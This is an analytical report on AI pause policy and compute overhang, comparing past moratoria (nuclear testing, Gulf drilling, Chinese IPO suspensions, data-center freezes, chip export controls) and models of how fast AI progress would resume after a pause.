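The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in autumn 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, without agreeing on inspections or a lasting end date. Testing had surged beforehand. The three countries carried out 116 tests in 1958, up from 55 in 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

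Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged in January 1960 that his country would not test nuclear weapons unless the Western nations did. At the end of August 1961, after 34 months without a test, he abruptly abandoned the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the next day, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Soviet government chose when to resume, so the American government had no date to plan for.

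The moratorium covered only explosions, so either side could prepare for more tests while it lasted. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) found that during the moratorium the Soviet Union built a large test area on that Arctic archipelago for explosions of around 100 megatons. The Soviet Union also began digging tunnels there for underground tests in 1960, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. During the tests, Time's *The Atom* reported that most American experts had concluded the Soviet Union must have prepared for at least a year.

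*An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume that fall, and how someone at the meeting proposed a 100-megaton bomb. It became the largest bomb ever tested, and the scientists had it ready in under four months, partly because they could reuse the casing of an older one. Soviet engineers had prepared that older bomb in 1956, with a planned yield of 20 to 30 megatons, but officials postponed the test because nobody could reliably predict the blast and fallout. They later scrapped everything except the casing, which had been very hard to make. Meanwhile, two young physicists had found a more efficient way to transfer energy from a bomb's fission trigger to its fusion fuel, and a test in February 1958 had confirmed that it worked. The new bomb was the same size and weight as the old one and more than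 twice as powerful.

This looks like a small overhang, but the moratorium did not create all of it, because both the casing and the new method existed before testing stopped. The larger yield also went beyond what the designers could calculate. Shortly before the test, a colleague of project leader Andrei Sakharov decided that the design would fail. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove it, and he changed the design only days before the explosion. He had already halved the yield to 50 megatons to reduce the fallout.

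The table combines the Arms Control Association's counts with the figures of Khalturin and colleagues for atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya.

| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | British tests | Atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya | Their total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 24 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
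| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 24 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 35 | 132.7 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet Union made up for all the tests it lost to the moratorium. At its 1958 rate, it would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all in the last 16 months. The United States carried out 106 in those four years, but would have carried out 308 at its 1958 rate or 128 at its 1957 rate.

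Soviet tests also became larger. At Novaya Zemlya, the 24 tests of autumn 1961 released five times as much energy as the 24 tests of 1958. More than half of the 1961 total came from one bomb, whose yield Soviet officials put at 50 megatons and some Russian scientists at 58. The other 23 tests averaged 1.2 to 1.6 megatons, about twice the 1958 average.

The United States could restart only part of its program quickly. It resumed underground testing in Nevada within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but the site was suitable only for low yields. On 2 November 1961, President John F. Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, which began in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones. In a speech released as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that American scientists had analyzed the results of the 1958 tests repeatedly and could learn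 nothing more without new data. He also rejected another moratorium in which the laboratories stayed ready to test, arguing that top scientists in a free society would not concentrate on "an experiment which may or may not take place on an uncertain date".

Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision to test, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. In January 1963, when he postponed some underground tests during treaty talks, he said the country was keeping its ability to resume at any time (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). But the laboratories had just finished a large series, and the postponement was only weeks or months long. His argument about staff applies to an AI pause with a low hazard rate of ending, since few good researchers would spend years preparing a training run that might never happen.

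The nuclear testing moratorium ended when it did for political reasons. Khrushchev wanted to look tough during a crisis over Berlin, and he judged Kennedy to be weak. The 1962 peak of 178 tests worldwide could reflect both a backlog from the moratorium and a rush to test before the next ban. Sakharov hoped that the 1961 series would produce so much data that it would be the last in the atmosphere, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that ended their atmospheric tests.

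### Deepwater drilling after October 2010

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the end of May, the US government ordered a six-month halt to work on 33 exploratory deepwater wells and to approvals of new ones, but let existing wells keep producing. A federal judge blocked the order in June. The Interior Department issued a new one in July, due to end on 30 November, but Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted it on 12 October.

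Companies therefore had a rough end date but did not know which safety rules would follow. They could plan wells during the halt, but a deepwater rig costs several hundred thousand dollars a day to hire, even when idle. In July the rig owner Diamond Offshore announced it was sending one of its rigs to Egypt.

Drilling did not surge after the deepwater moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico ended in October 2010. The regulator issued its first deepwater drilling permit after the ban on 28 February 2011, four and a half months later, and that permit only let Noble Energy resume a well it had begun before the halt. Operators first had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and the industry had to develop equipment to do that. By 2012 roughly as many rigs were drilling in deep water as before the Deepwater Horizon spill. Oil production from the federal waters of the Gulf fell from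 about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to about 1.26 million in 2013 and did not pass its 2010 level until 2016, according to the EIA. The halt explains only part of that decline, because old fields produce less each year and new ones take years to develop.

Oil companies also had little reason to race, because each holds exclusive leases and the oil stays where it is. A lease expires if the company doesn't drill in time, but in 2011 the government extended the leases that the halt had affected. An AI company has no lease on the next model, so it would have more reason to hurry. It could still be delayed, as the oil companies were, if a pause ended before the approval system was ready, which might happen under the Sanders and Casar bill.

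### Stock-market listings in China

China's securities regulator has several times suspended all initial public offerings, generally because share prices were falling. It has announced neither the start nor the end of these suspensions in advance. In October 2012 it stopped holding its weekly review meetings. The financial press expected a short interruption, but the suspension lasted until January 2014.

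Cong and Howell (2018), in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, studied how China's IPO suspensions affected companies that were ready to list. They took 350 firms that the regulator had approved in the 12 months before one of two suspensions, the first from September 2008 to July 2009 and the second beginning in 2012. Firms approved early in those 12 months listed after about three months, the normal processing time. Firms approved later were caught by the suspension and waited 16 months on average. Approval took two to three years, so companies could hardly have timed it to avoid a suspension. The two groups had also looked alike beforehand.

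In the year after approval, the delayed firms filed 28% fewer patent applications than the others. Their patents also seemed to be worse, since other patents cited them 36% to 46% less. The delayed firms invested less in buildings and equipment too, but that effect disappeared once they had listed. They still filed 23% fewer patent applications in the third year after approval, when all the firms in the comparison had listed, and 16% to 18% fewer in the fourth year.

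Cong and Howell estimate that the delayed firms would need 7.7 years to close the gap. They report that applications were falling by 2.11% a year in the delayed group and rising by 2.15% a year in the other, but at those rates the gap would never close. Swapping the rates gives 7.7 years, so the paper probably has them reversed. Either way, the estimate extrapolates far beyond a few years of data.

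A company that cannot sell shares has less money and less certainty, either of which could reduce its research. Cong and Howell think uncertainty mattered more. State-owned firms, which can borrow easily, lost as much as private ones. Firms that had venture capital or private equity backing lost more, although they could presumably have asked their backers for money. Small differences in normal processing time had no effect on patents. Cong and Howell acknowledge that this evidence does not rule out a shortage of money as a cause.

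The damage may have lasted because research builds on earlier research, so a team that falls behind starts its next project from a worse position. Managers may also have become more cautious. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Government Interventions in Initial Public Offerings and Firm Innovation in China* notes that firms that changed their chief executive innovated more after a suspension than firms that kept the same one.

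The study compares delayed firms with luckier ones, so it can't show whether Chinese innovation as a whole fell. An AI pause would delay every lab at once, so labs would fall behind one another in this way only if some prepared better than others. The contrast between equipment and research is more useful for AI, because it suggests that companies could catch up on postponed purchases of chips and buildings within a year or two, while a research group that slowed down would take longer to recover.

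Any rush to list also depended on the regulator, which processed applicants in order. In late 2016, a year after a later suspension had ended, 726 firms were in its queue. In 2017, 438 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken about 20 months, even with no new applicants.

### Heninger's search for overhangs

In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger searched for overhangs in other technologies for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He was looking for a case where progress had followed a clear trend, stopped for a reason outside the technology, such as a law or a war, and then returned to the trend unusually fast because an important input had improved during the pause. Chips are such an input for AI, as engines are for fast cars.

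Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress and at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed. He concluded that overhangs are at least uncommon, and that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at the old rate or a slower one.

Heninger's closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and made no major progress until 1963. Jet engines improved enormously in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until the late 1950s. After a jet-powered car broke the record, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Optical fibers looked like a better example of a pause and recovery, but Heninger excluded them because the pause came from a technical difficulty. Engineers had to solve three problems at once before the next generation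 of cables would work.

Heninger found even less evidence of a surge after bans. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became much more productive. Heninger could not find comparable data on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In 1974 biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the work under strict guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and the rules have remained tighter than before the pause.

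Heninger thinks this is typical. When a temporary ban is due to end, the coalition that won it still exists, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban, and the students are slower to come back. A ban may also slow improvements in the technology's inputs by reducing demand for them. This is more likely with AI than with fast cars, because AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, while fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

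Several readers thought Heninger's own evidence pointed the other way. One argued that nuclear power has an overhang of unused reactor designs, and that if rules were loosened, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt itself and faster afterward. Another offered aircraft carriers as an example. The United States built few warships under the naval treaties while aircraft kept improving, and by this reader's count, which gives small carriers less weight, its carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. A naval writer objected that the war caused this growth and would have done so without the treaties. Heninger also looked at data on total warship tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but he discarded the data because some figures were wrong by about a factor of ten.

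The carrier reader also pointed out that an overhang doesn't require a full recovery. If AI training stopped from 2030 to 2035, models in 2040 would be weaker than they would have been without the pause, but there could still be an unusually large jump in 2035. This is a good objection because Heninger looked for a return to the old trend, and a dangerous jump could fall well short of it.

Most of his hundreds of graphs show technologies that nobody paused, so they can't show what happens after a pause. He bases his "no" mainly on a handful of bans and one war, and he did not examine nuclear testing, which fits his description better than most of the cases he considered.

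According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, AI might differ because its progress may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Many other technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. Heninger's point about demand counters this argument, and which of them is right depends on the kind of pause. Under a training cap, companies would keep buying chips for inference, giving chipmakers the money and customers to keep improving their chips. An international pause that idled most chips would remove many of those customers.

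### What separates the cases

| Case | Preparation during the halt | Main inputs | Rivalry | Who knew the end date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, Britain | Designs and orders | Shipyards, steel and guns | Strong | Everyone, two years ahead | Five ships started in seven months |
| Nuclear tests, Soviet Union | Test sites and bomb parts | Stored | Strong | The Soviet government | All lost tests made up within 16 months |
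| Nuclear tests, United States | Much less | Staff drifted to other work | Strong | Nobody in the US | Atmospheric tests after eight months |
| Gulf drilling | Plans only | Some rigs left | Weak | Roughly known, but not the new rules | First drilling permit after four and a half months, for a well begun before the halt |
| Chinese listings | Anything except listing | Money from shares delayed | Moderate | Nobody | Fewer patents for at least four years |
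| Land speed record | Little during the war | Jet engines improved | Weak | Nobody | Two years of fast progress, below the old trend |

The two nuclear cases are the most informative pair because the moratorium lasted equally long for both countries and each feared the other. The Soviet Union prepared and knew when testing would resume, and it made up all the tests it had missed. The United States had not prepared and did not know when testing would resume, and it needed eight months to restart its largest tests. Preparation probably explains much of the difference, but Kennedy also wanted to limit fallout and chose a smaller series than his laboratories could have carried out.

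A company under a training cap would be as free to prepare as the Soviet Union was during the nuclear test moratorium, and it could stockpile much more. It could hold three years of new chips, while the Soviet designers reused one bomb casing. Under a full research halt, the company would be more like the American laboratories of 1961, with old results and a scattered staff. If labs in one country prepared secretly while those in another obeyed the spirit of the pause, the gap in readiness could be larger than any lead either group had before the pause.

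A known end date seems less important than the theory of runs might suggest. Britain used the known date to start on the first day, while Japan and the United States waited ten months. The Soviet surge surprised everyone outside the country. The oil companies and the Chinese firms were slower to restart because a regulator had to approve each project. An approval queue would also slow AI companies, even if they had stockpiled chips.

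These cases can't show how common surges are, because of how they were selected. The battleships and the nuclear tests were included because a burst followed, and the drilling halt and the Chinese suspensions because they seemed likely to show the opposite. Six cases are also too few to choose between several explanations that fit equally well. For example, both clear surges came from governments that were arming against each other and could spend taxpayers' money, while both slow recoveries came from private companies that needed permission. Leading AI companies fit neither group, because they are private but compete almost as hard as rival navies.

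A list of moratoria that ended also leaves out the ones that lasted, and a pause that never ends produces no surge. The United States, Britain and Russia have not exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since their 1963 treaty banning such tests took effect.

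## What AI companies and data-center builders have done under restrictions so far

Since 2022, the United States has limited which chips Chinese companies may buy, hundreds of American communities have stopped approving data centers, Texas froze permits for them, and a federal order took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. These cases show how AI companies and their suppliers react when a government blocks one option and leaves others available. They can't show what labs do when a training ban ends, because frontier training continued throughout.

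### Hundreds of moratoria and three delayed projects

Local data-center moratoria multiplied in 2026. In Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, the operator of a public tracker counted 55 in force in April and 183 in early August. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a post from a cooling-equipment company, counted at least 42 new local bans between 2 June and 29 July, about five a week. By October one count had passed 300, while Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a much higher total that includes permanent bans.

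Most of the local measures are pauses that give officials time to write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). New York was the first state to halt construction statewide (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). Oregon widened an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air pollution and water discharge permits, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

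| Place | What stopped | Start (2026) | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New hyperscale (very large) data centers | Mid-July | Planned for one year |
| Nashville | New data-center development | July | 1 December 2026 |
| Texas, grid | Approvals of new grid connections | 3 August | When an audit finishes; report due 10 December 2026 |
| Texas, environment | Air-pollution and stormwater permits | 21 September | Mid-November 2026 |
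| Oregon | Air and water-discharge permits | 9 October | 1 July 2027 |

Local moratoriums have delayed few data centers so far. In October, SemiAnalysis counted about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with a local moratorium, but considered only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, likely to be late (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Its September estimate was 1.5 gigawatts delayed out of roughly 20. Neither delay estimate includes the Texas permit freeze.

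According to SemiAnalysis, most moratoria don't cover the relevant site, permit or time period. A county's moratorium doesn't apply in the next county, and it doesn't affect projects that already have their approvals or won't need one until it expires. Timing alone can leave many projects unaffected. If a county has 16 planned data centers that each need one county approval, spread evenly over the next four years, a one-year moratorium delays four of them by an average of six months and doesn't affect the other twelve. The four delayed approvals can then all come in the same week, so even a moratorium that causes very little delay can produce a small cluster of approvals when it ends.

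The count may be too low. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to people who invest in data centers, and it has argued for months that moratoria matter little. A project-by-project count also leaves out data centers that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Korolov cites a much gloomier figure from Data Center Watch, which found at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But few moratoria existed then, so something else, such as a refused rezoning, probably held up most of those projects.

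Developers have also gone to court to keep existing approvals. The law firm WilmerHale's review *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a suit by ECO TIP West against Chatham County, North Carolina. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after a county zoning permit confirmed that the site allowed one. It argues that state law therefore protects the project from the county's moratorium. If courts accept such claims, developers elsewhere will have a reason to get permits and start spending early, much as solar developers bought equipment early to lock in tax credits.

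Land buyers are hedging differently, through contract terms. Torys' *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment* (2026) advises investors to ask for longer site inspection periods and the right to cancel if zoning falls through. The law firm adds that aggressive buyers may want a similar exit in case of a moratorium like New York's. Such a contract turns an irreversible purchase into a real option. The seller takes on the risk and will presumably want a higher price.

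Some of the blocked investment has probably moved. Iceotope argues in a post that it relocates rather than disappears, but Iceotope is a vendor and did not track projects between counties. Its claim fits Falk and Shelton's finding that manufacturing moved to neighboring states around contested elections. Moving gets harder as the closed area grows. Texas alone accounts for close to 30% of the capacity that Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add in 2028.

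*Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reported in October that the large US cloud companies are starting more data-center construction than ever before. Forty campuses due in 2027 are in an advanced stage of construction and total more than 24 gigawatts. Some of these companies may have hurried to break ground before a moratorium reached them, but demand for compute is enough to explain the record. Projects due later are most at risk. Barkin and colleagues expect 62.2 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2028, and builders had not started most of it by the November elections.

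### Texas stops and restarts

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data center proposed for connection to the state's main grid and stopped approvals of new connections until the audit finished. He was running for re-election, and opposition to data centers had been growing all year among voters of both parties. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had already planned to check some proposals, but the order changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). Developers soon had a rough end date because ERCOT was aiming to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

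Texas had an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests in its queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served. *Texas Races to Unfreeze 1,800 Data Center Projects as Developers Rush Permits* (BigGo Finance, 2026), a news aggregator's digest, reports that data centers made up about 90% of the requests and that the queue was only 48 GW in 2023.

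Much of the Texas queue was never going to be built. At about 19 gigawatts a year, close to 30% of the 62.2 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects nationally in 2028, the queue would take roughly 25 years to build. BigGo Finance reports that large customers already approved in Texas used less than half their approved capacity at peak, and that regulators left 302 gigawatts of requests out of the first batch of studies. Developers claim places first and decide later whether to build. When the utility Exelon raised its required deposits, its list of likely projects shrank by 40%.

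A place in the Texas queue is a real option that costs very little, so companies hold far more places than they mean to use. The backlog at the end of an AI pause could be inflated for the same reason. If labs could reserve slots for training runs at almost no cost, a regulator could not tell how many of the planned runs would start. Three days after the order, Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts, about a tenth of the queue, and cost projects up to $15 billion.

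Data centers could get around the August order by running on their own gas-fired power plants instead of the grid. On 21 September Abbott closed this loophole by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data-center projects. The commission issues the air-pollution permits that gas-fired plants need and the stormwater permits for building sites.

Two advocacy groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the pause (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). An automated filing system had kept clearing construction permits. The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and went back to paper applications. By then a month had passed since the order, so the halt was probably close to complete for less than four weeks.

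Abbott lost the 3 November election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted for months that he would lift the freeze right after it. According to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, Abbott's office gave notice on 13 November, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after it had stopped.

Officially, the freeze ended because Texas had met a condition. In September Abbott had told the agency to wait for reviews by ERCOT and the state's water board. The November notice relied on ERCOT having finished collecting information about the effects on nearby communities. ERCOT had replies from 433 of 465 projects, which it considered enough for a meaningful analysis, but its findings were still four weeks away. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint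 of a Texas Tribune story, quotes Public Citizen's complaint that the agency had restarted without sharing any results. Developers would have forecast the end better by watching the polls and the calendar than by watching the audit. If an AI pause were set to end on a safety condition, companies might also learn to watch the polls and the calendar instead.

SpaceX received one of the first approvals, for a gas plant with 35 turbines and about 750 megawatts of capacity that will serve its proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase. The company evidently had its application ready. The agency has since approved several other projects (Hawking 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*).

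Developers have about nine weeks between the restart and 19 January, when Hinojosa takes office. She has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until legislators pass protections for residents. Under the theory of runs, companies rush after a halt only if they expect another restriction, as developers in Texas now do. BigGo Finance reports that developers are hurrying to file, but it gives no count of applications, so the size of the rush is unknown.

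The rush, whatever its size, will probably show up first in permit applications. A permit costs little next to a data center, and one issued before January would presumably remain valid under a moratorium on new permits. Builders also still need power. Abbott tied the August halt on grid connections to ERCOT's audit, and BigGo Finance does not expect quick processing of new requests even after the report. Projects that bring their own gas plant, like SpaceX's, are best placed to use the window.

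A rush can also change the restriction that follows it. According to Mesa, the investment firm TD Cowen expects the late burst of permits to make Democrats press Hinojosa harder for strict limits, making an early settlement with developers less likely. She has softened her tone since winning and told CNN that she does not hate data centers. If she imposes a moratorium, it could be long. The legislature sits until the end of May, and most bills it passes would not take effect before 1 September 2027. Two days before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that a continuous freeze starting in September 2026 would last about eight months if it ended with the session and close to a year if it lasted until the new laws took effect. They thought some projects could absorb a restart around December, but a campus racing to open in 2027 might not be able to.

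### Nashville's known date

Nashville's data-center moratorium ended on 1 December, and developers knew in advance both the end date and the rules that would follow. According to Focal News' *Nashville's Data Center Moratorium Ends Dec. 1, Opening Door to New Projects* (2026), the city approved new zoning regulations in July, alongside the moratorium. The outlet calls the moratorium year-long but also dates it from July, which would make it five months, so its length is uncertain.

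In Texas, by contrast, developers had only a rough date and still do not know what the next governor will require. Under Stokey's model, a firm that already knows the new rules has no reason to wait for them. Nashville's developers could therefore have finished their applications in the autumn and filed them all on the first day of the restart. The restart is only four days old, too recent to show whether they did. Even a burst of applications would be weak evidence about a national pause, because a developer in a hurry could have built outside the city all along. Building nearby may be getting harder, since officials in neighboring Franklin voted in November to advance a half-mile buffer around new data centers.

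### Nineteen days without two models

The restriction that most directly affected a frontier lab's products was much shorter. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Official policy gave companies little reason to expect this. An executive order from the same month calls only for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government early access to top models, and disclaims any licensing requirement.

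The withdrawal cut off access to the models, but Anthropic could still train, run experiments and buy chips, so the order worked like a brief release ban rather than a training cap. When it ended, customers regained access to existing models. Nineteen days was also too short for a company to build up an overhang or lose its staff.

The lasting effect of the restrictions is on what companies expect. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A lab must now allow for the chance that it pays for a training run and then cannot sell the model for a while. A 19-day gap would cost only about 5% of a year's sales, but a lab can't know in advance that the gap will be short. Subsidy cuts to existing wind farms created a similar risk and discouraged investors from building early. A lab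 that expected a training pause would have less reason to rush out a last model if it thought the government might withdraw that model too.

### Chinese chip buyers

Chinese AI companies have the longest experience of restrictions that tighten without much warning. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a license. Nvidia designed slower versions, the A800 and H800, to stay within the limits. Chinese buyers expected the limits to tighten again, so they stocked up. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $1 billion for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024.

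On 17 October 2023 the United States extended the controls to the slower chips. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply it at once. Four-fifths of the orders, by value, were for delivery the following year and now needed a license. Stockpiling protects a buyer from a ban only to the extent that the chips arrive before it takes effect.

Those chips stayed useful for a long time. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the United States had stopped their sale. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from that memory in the first half of the year. The United States restricted its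 sale to China that December.

The pattern returned in 2025 with the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to The Information. In April the U.S. government began requiring a license for the H20 as well. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended that month and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. DeepSeek's success that winter had also raised demand for AI services across China, so fear of a ban was not the only motive for the orders.

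The H20 is also a rare case of a government reversing a restriction on compute. In July 2025 the United States said it would grant licenses again. Chinese firms rushed to place orders, and Nvidia ordered 300,000 more chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to Reuters. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them, so the surge in orders did not lead to a surge in deliveries. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. An international pause would likewise need every party to lift it, and any one of them could keep its own labs waiting.

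Export controls give companies a stronger motive to stockpile chips beforehand than a training cap would, because labs could keep buying chips under a cap. Suppose a ban would raise the cost of equivalent compute by half, the interest rate is 4%, and a chip loses a third of its value each year. The rule for how early a firm should buy a machine before a subsidy expires then implies that it is worth buying chips up to about 16 months before using them. If labs expected governments to restrict chip purchases as well as training, they would start hoarding before the pause began, and any chips delivered in time would still be available when it ended.

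## Models of AI progress after a pause

Companies with a stock of chips can start large training runs on the day a pause ends, but how fast AI improves after that also depends on methods, experiments and people. Published estimates range from no speed-up to a year of progress in about a day. The differences come mainly from assumptions about how much compute accumulates during the pause and how much faster research goes with more of it.

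### Two simple models

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. In the other, labs return at once to the trend they would have followed without a pause. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, a lab's first run after a two-year pause would be as large as its last one before the pause in the first case, and 25 times larger in the second. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between the two but does not know where.

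One question is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been only slightly weaker, most of the progress up to GPT-4 came from compute, and a lab that leaves a pause with far more chips could quickly train much better models. If it would have been much weaker, most of the progress came from better methods. The lab would then catch up only if its methods had kept improving during the pause, which is possible under a training cap but not under a full research halt.

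AI Impacts also asks whether a leading lab could quickly carry out a run of 10²⁸ operations, hundreds of times more than GPT-4 needed, without wasting most of the compute. If labs can use only a few times more compute than in their last run, they would have to scale up in steps before using all their chips, and progress would be closer to the pre-pause rate. Evidence from other technologies is inconclusive. AI Impacts doubts that a good historical match exists, and Heninger found overhangs uncommon.

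AI Impacts itself gives some reasons to doubt that labs would fully catch up after a pause. A lab learns from each training run how to do a larger one, so a run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data, and help build their successors. During a pause, a lab gains less of this experience and fewer of these benefits.

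Opponents of a pause usually assume that AI progress would return to the trend almost immediately. Governments would find it hard to stop chip research, since ordinary electronics need better chips too. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two and a half years, it buys 16 times as much after ten years. Lifting the pause in one step would make all that extra compute available for training at once, and even a gradual end would let companies add compute faster than they would have without a pause. AI might then pass through its most dangerous stages in weeks, leaving researchers little time to study each model before the next one arrived.

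AI Impacts agrees that safety researchers gain more from a month with strong models than from a month with weak ones. But *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a pause gives researchers more time whenever dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. It argues that they lose much time with strong models only if labs use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

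### Gan's catch-up formula

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses an equation in place of the two extremes. It models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. A pause in the model therefore begins when AI can already do all of a lab's programming.

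Capability F rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

where K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it uses for research on stronger models. The term φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises as AI gets better at helping. Because of the square root, four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, (xK)^½, doubles every 12 months. After t months it has grown by a factor of e^(γt), where γ = ln 2/12.

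The total research a lab has completed by month t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. Reaching any given capability takes a fixed amount of it. If the lab pauses for δ months starting at month z, it loses the research it would have done in that time, which is

C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

It must make up this amount later. A capability that it would have reached at month t₀ without the pause therefore arrives at month t_p, where

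e^(γt_p) = e^(γt₀) + C

If a 12-month pause comes at the start, C is 2 − 1 = 1. Without the pause, the period would have ended at month 18, when e^(γt₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, and research capacity reaches 3.83 times its starting level at month 23.2, when the period now ends. The lab resumes at month 12, so it does 18 months of work in 11.2 months, and the 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months.

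When the pause ends, the lab starts from the capability level where it stopped. It then improves twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause, because its compute has quadrupled. This speed advantage shrinks to 35% by the end. The first new capabilities arrive almost 12 months late, and the halfway point arrives six months late.

Recent growth in compute has been slower than Gan assumes. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The table shows how many months the lab needs to finish the 18 months of work once a pause at the start ends. The columns for nine and six months use Gan's formula and keep the full-speed period at 18 months.

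| Length of pause | Old rate | Compute doubles every 9 months | Compute doubles every 6 months | Immediate return to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 12 |
| 12 months | 18 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 6 |
| 24 months | 18 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 36 months | 18 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0 |

If compute does not grow during the pause, the formula gives the old rate of progress. The faster compute grows, the closer the result is to an immediate return to the trend. Compute growth therefore strongly affects which simple model is more accurate. The length of the pause matters as much. After a one-year pause, catch-up is slow enough that the LessWrong essay's objection has some merit, but after a three-year pause it takes only a few months.

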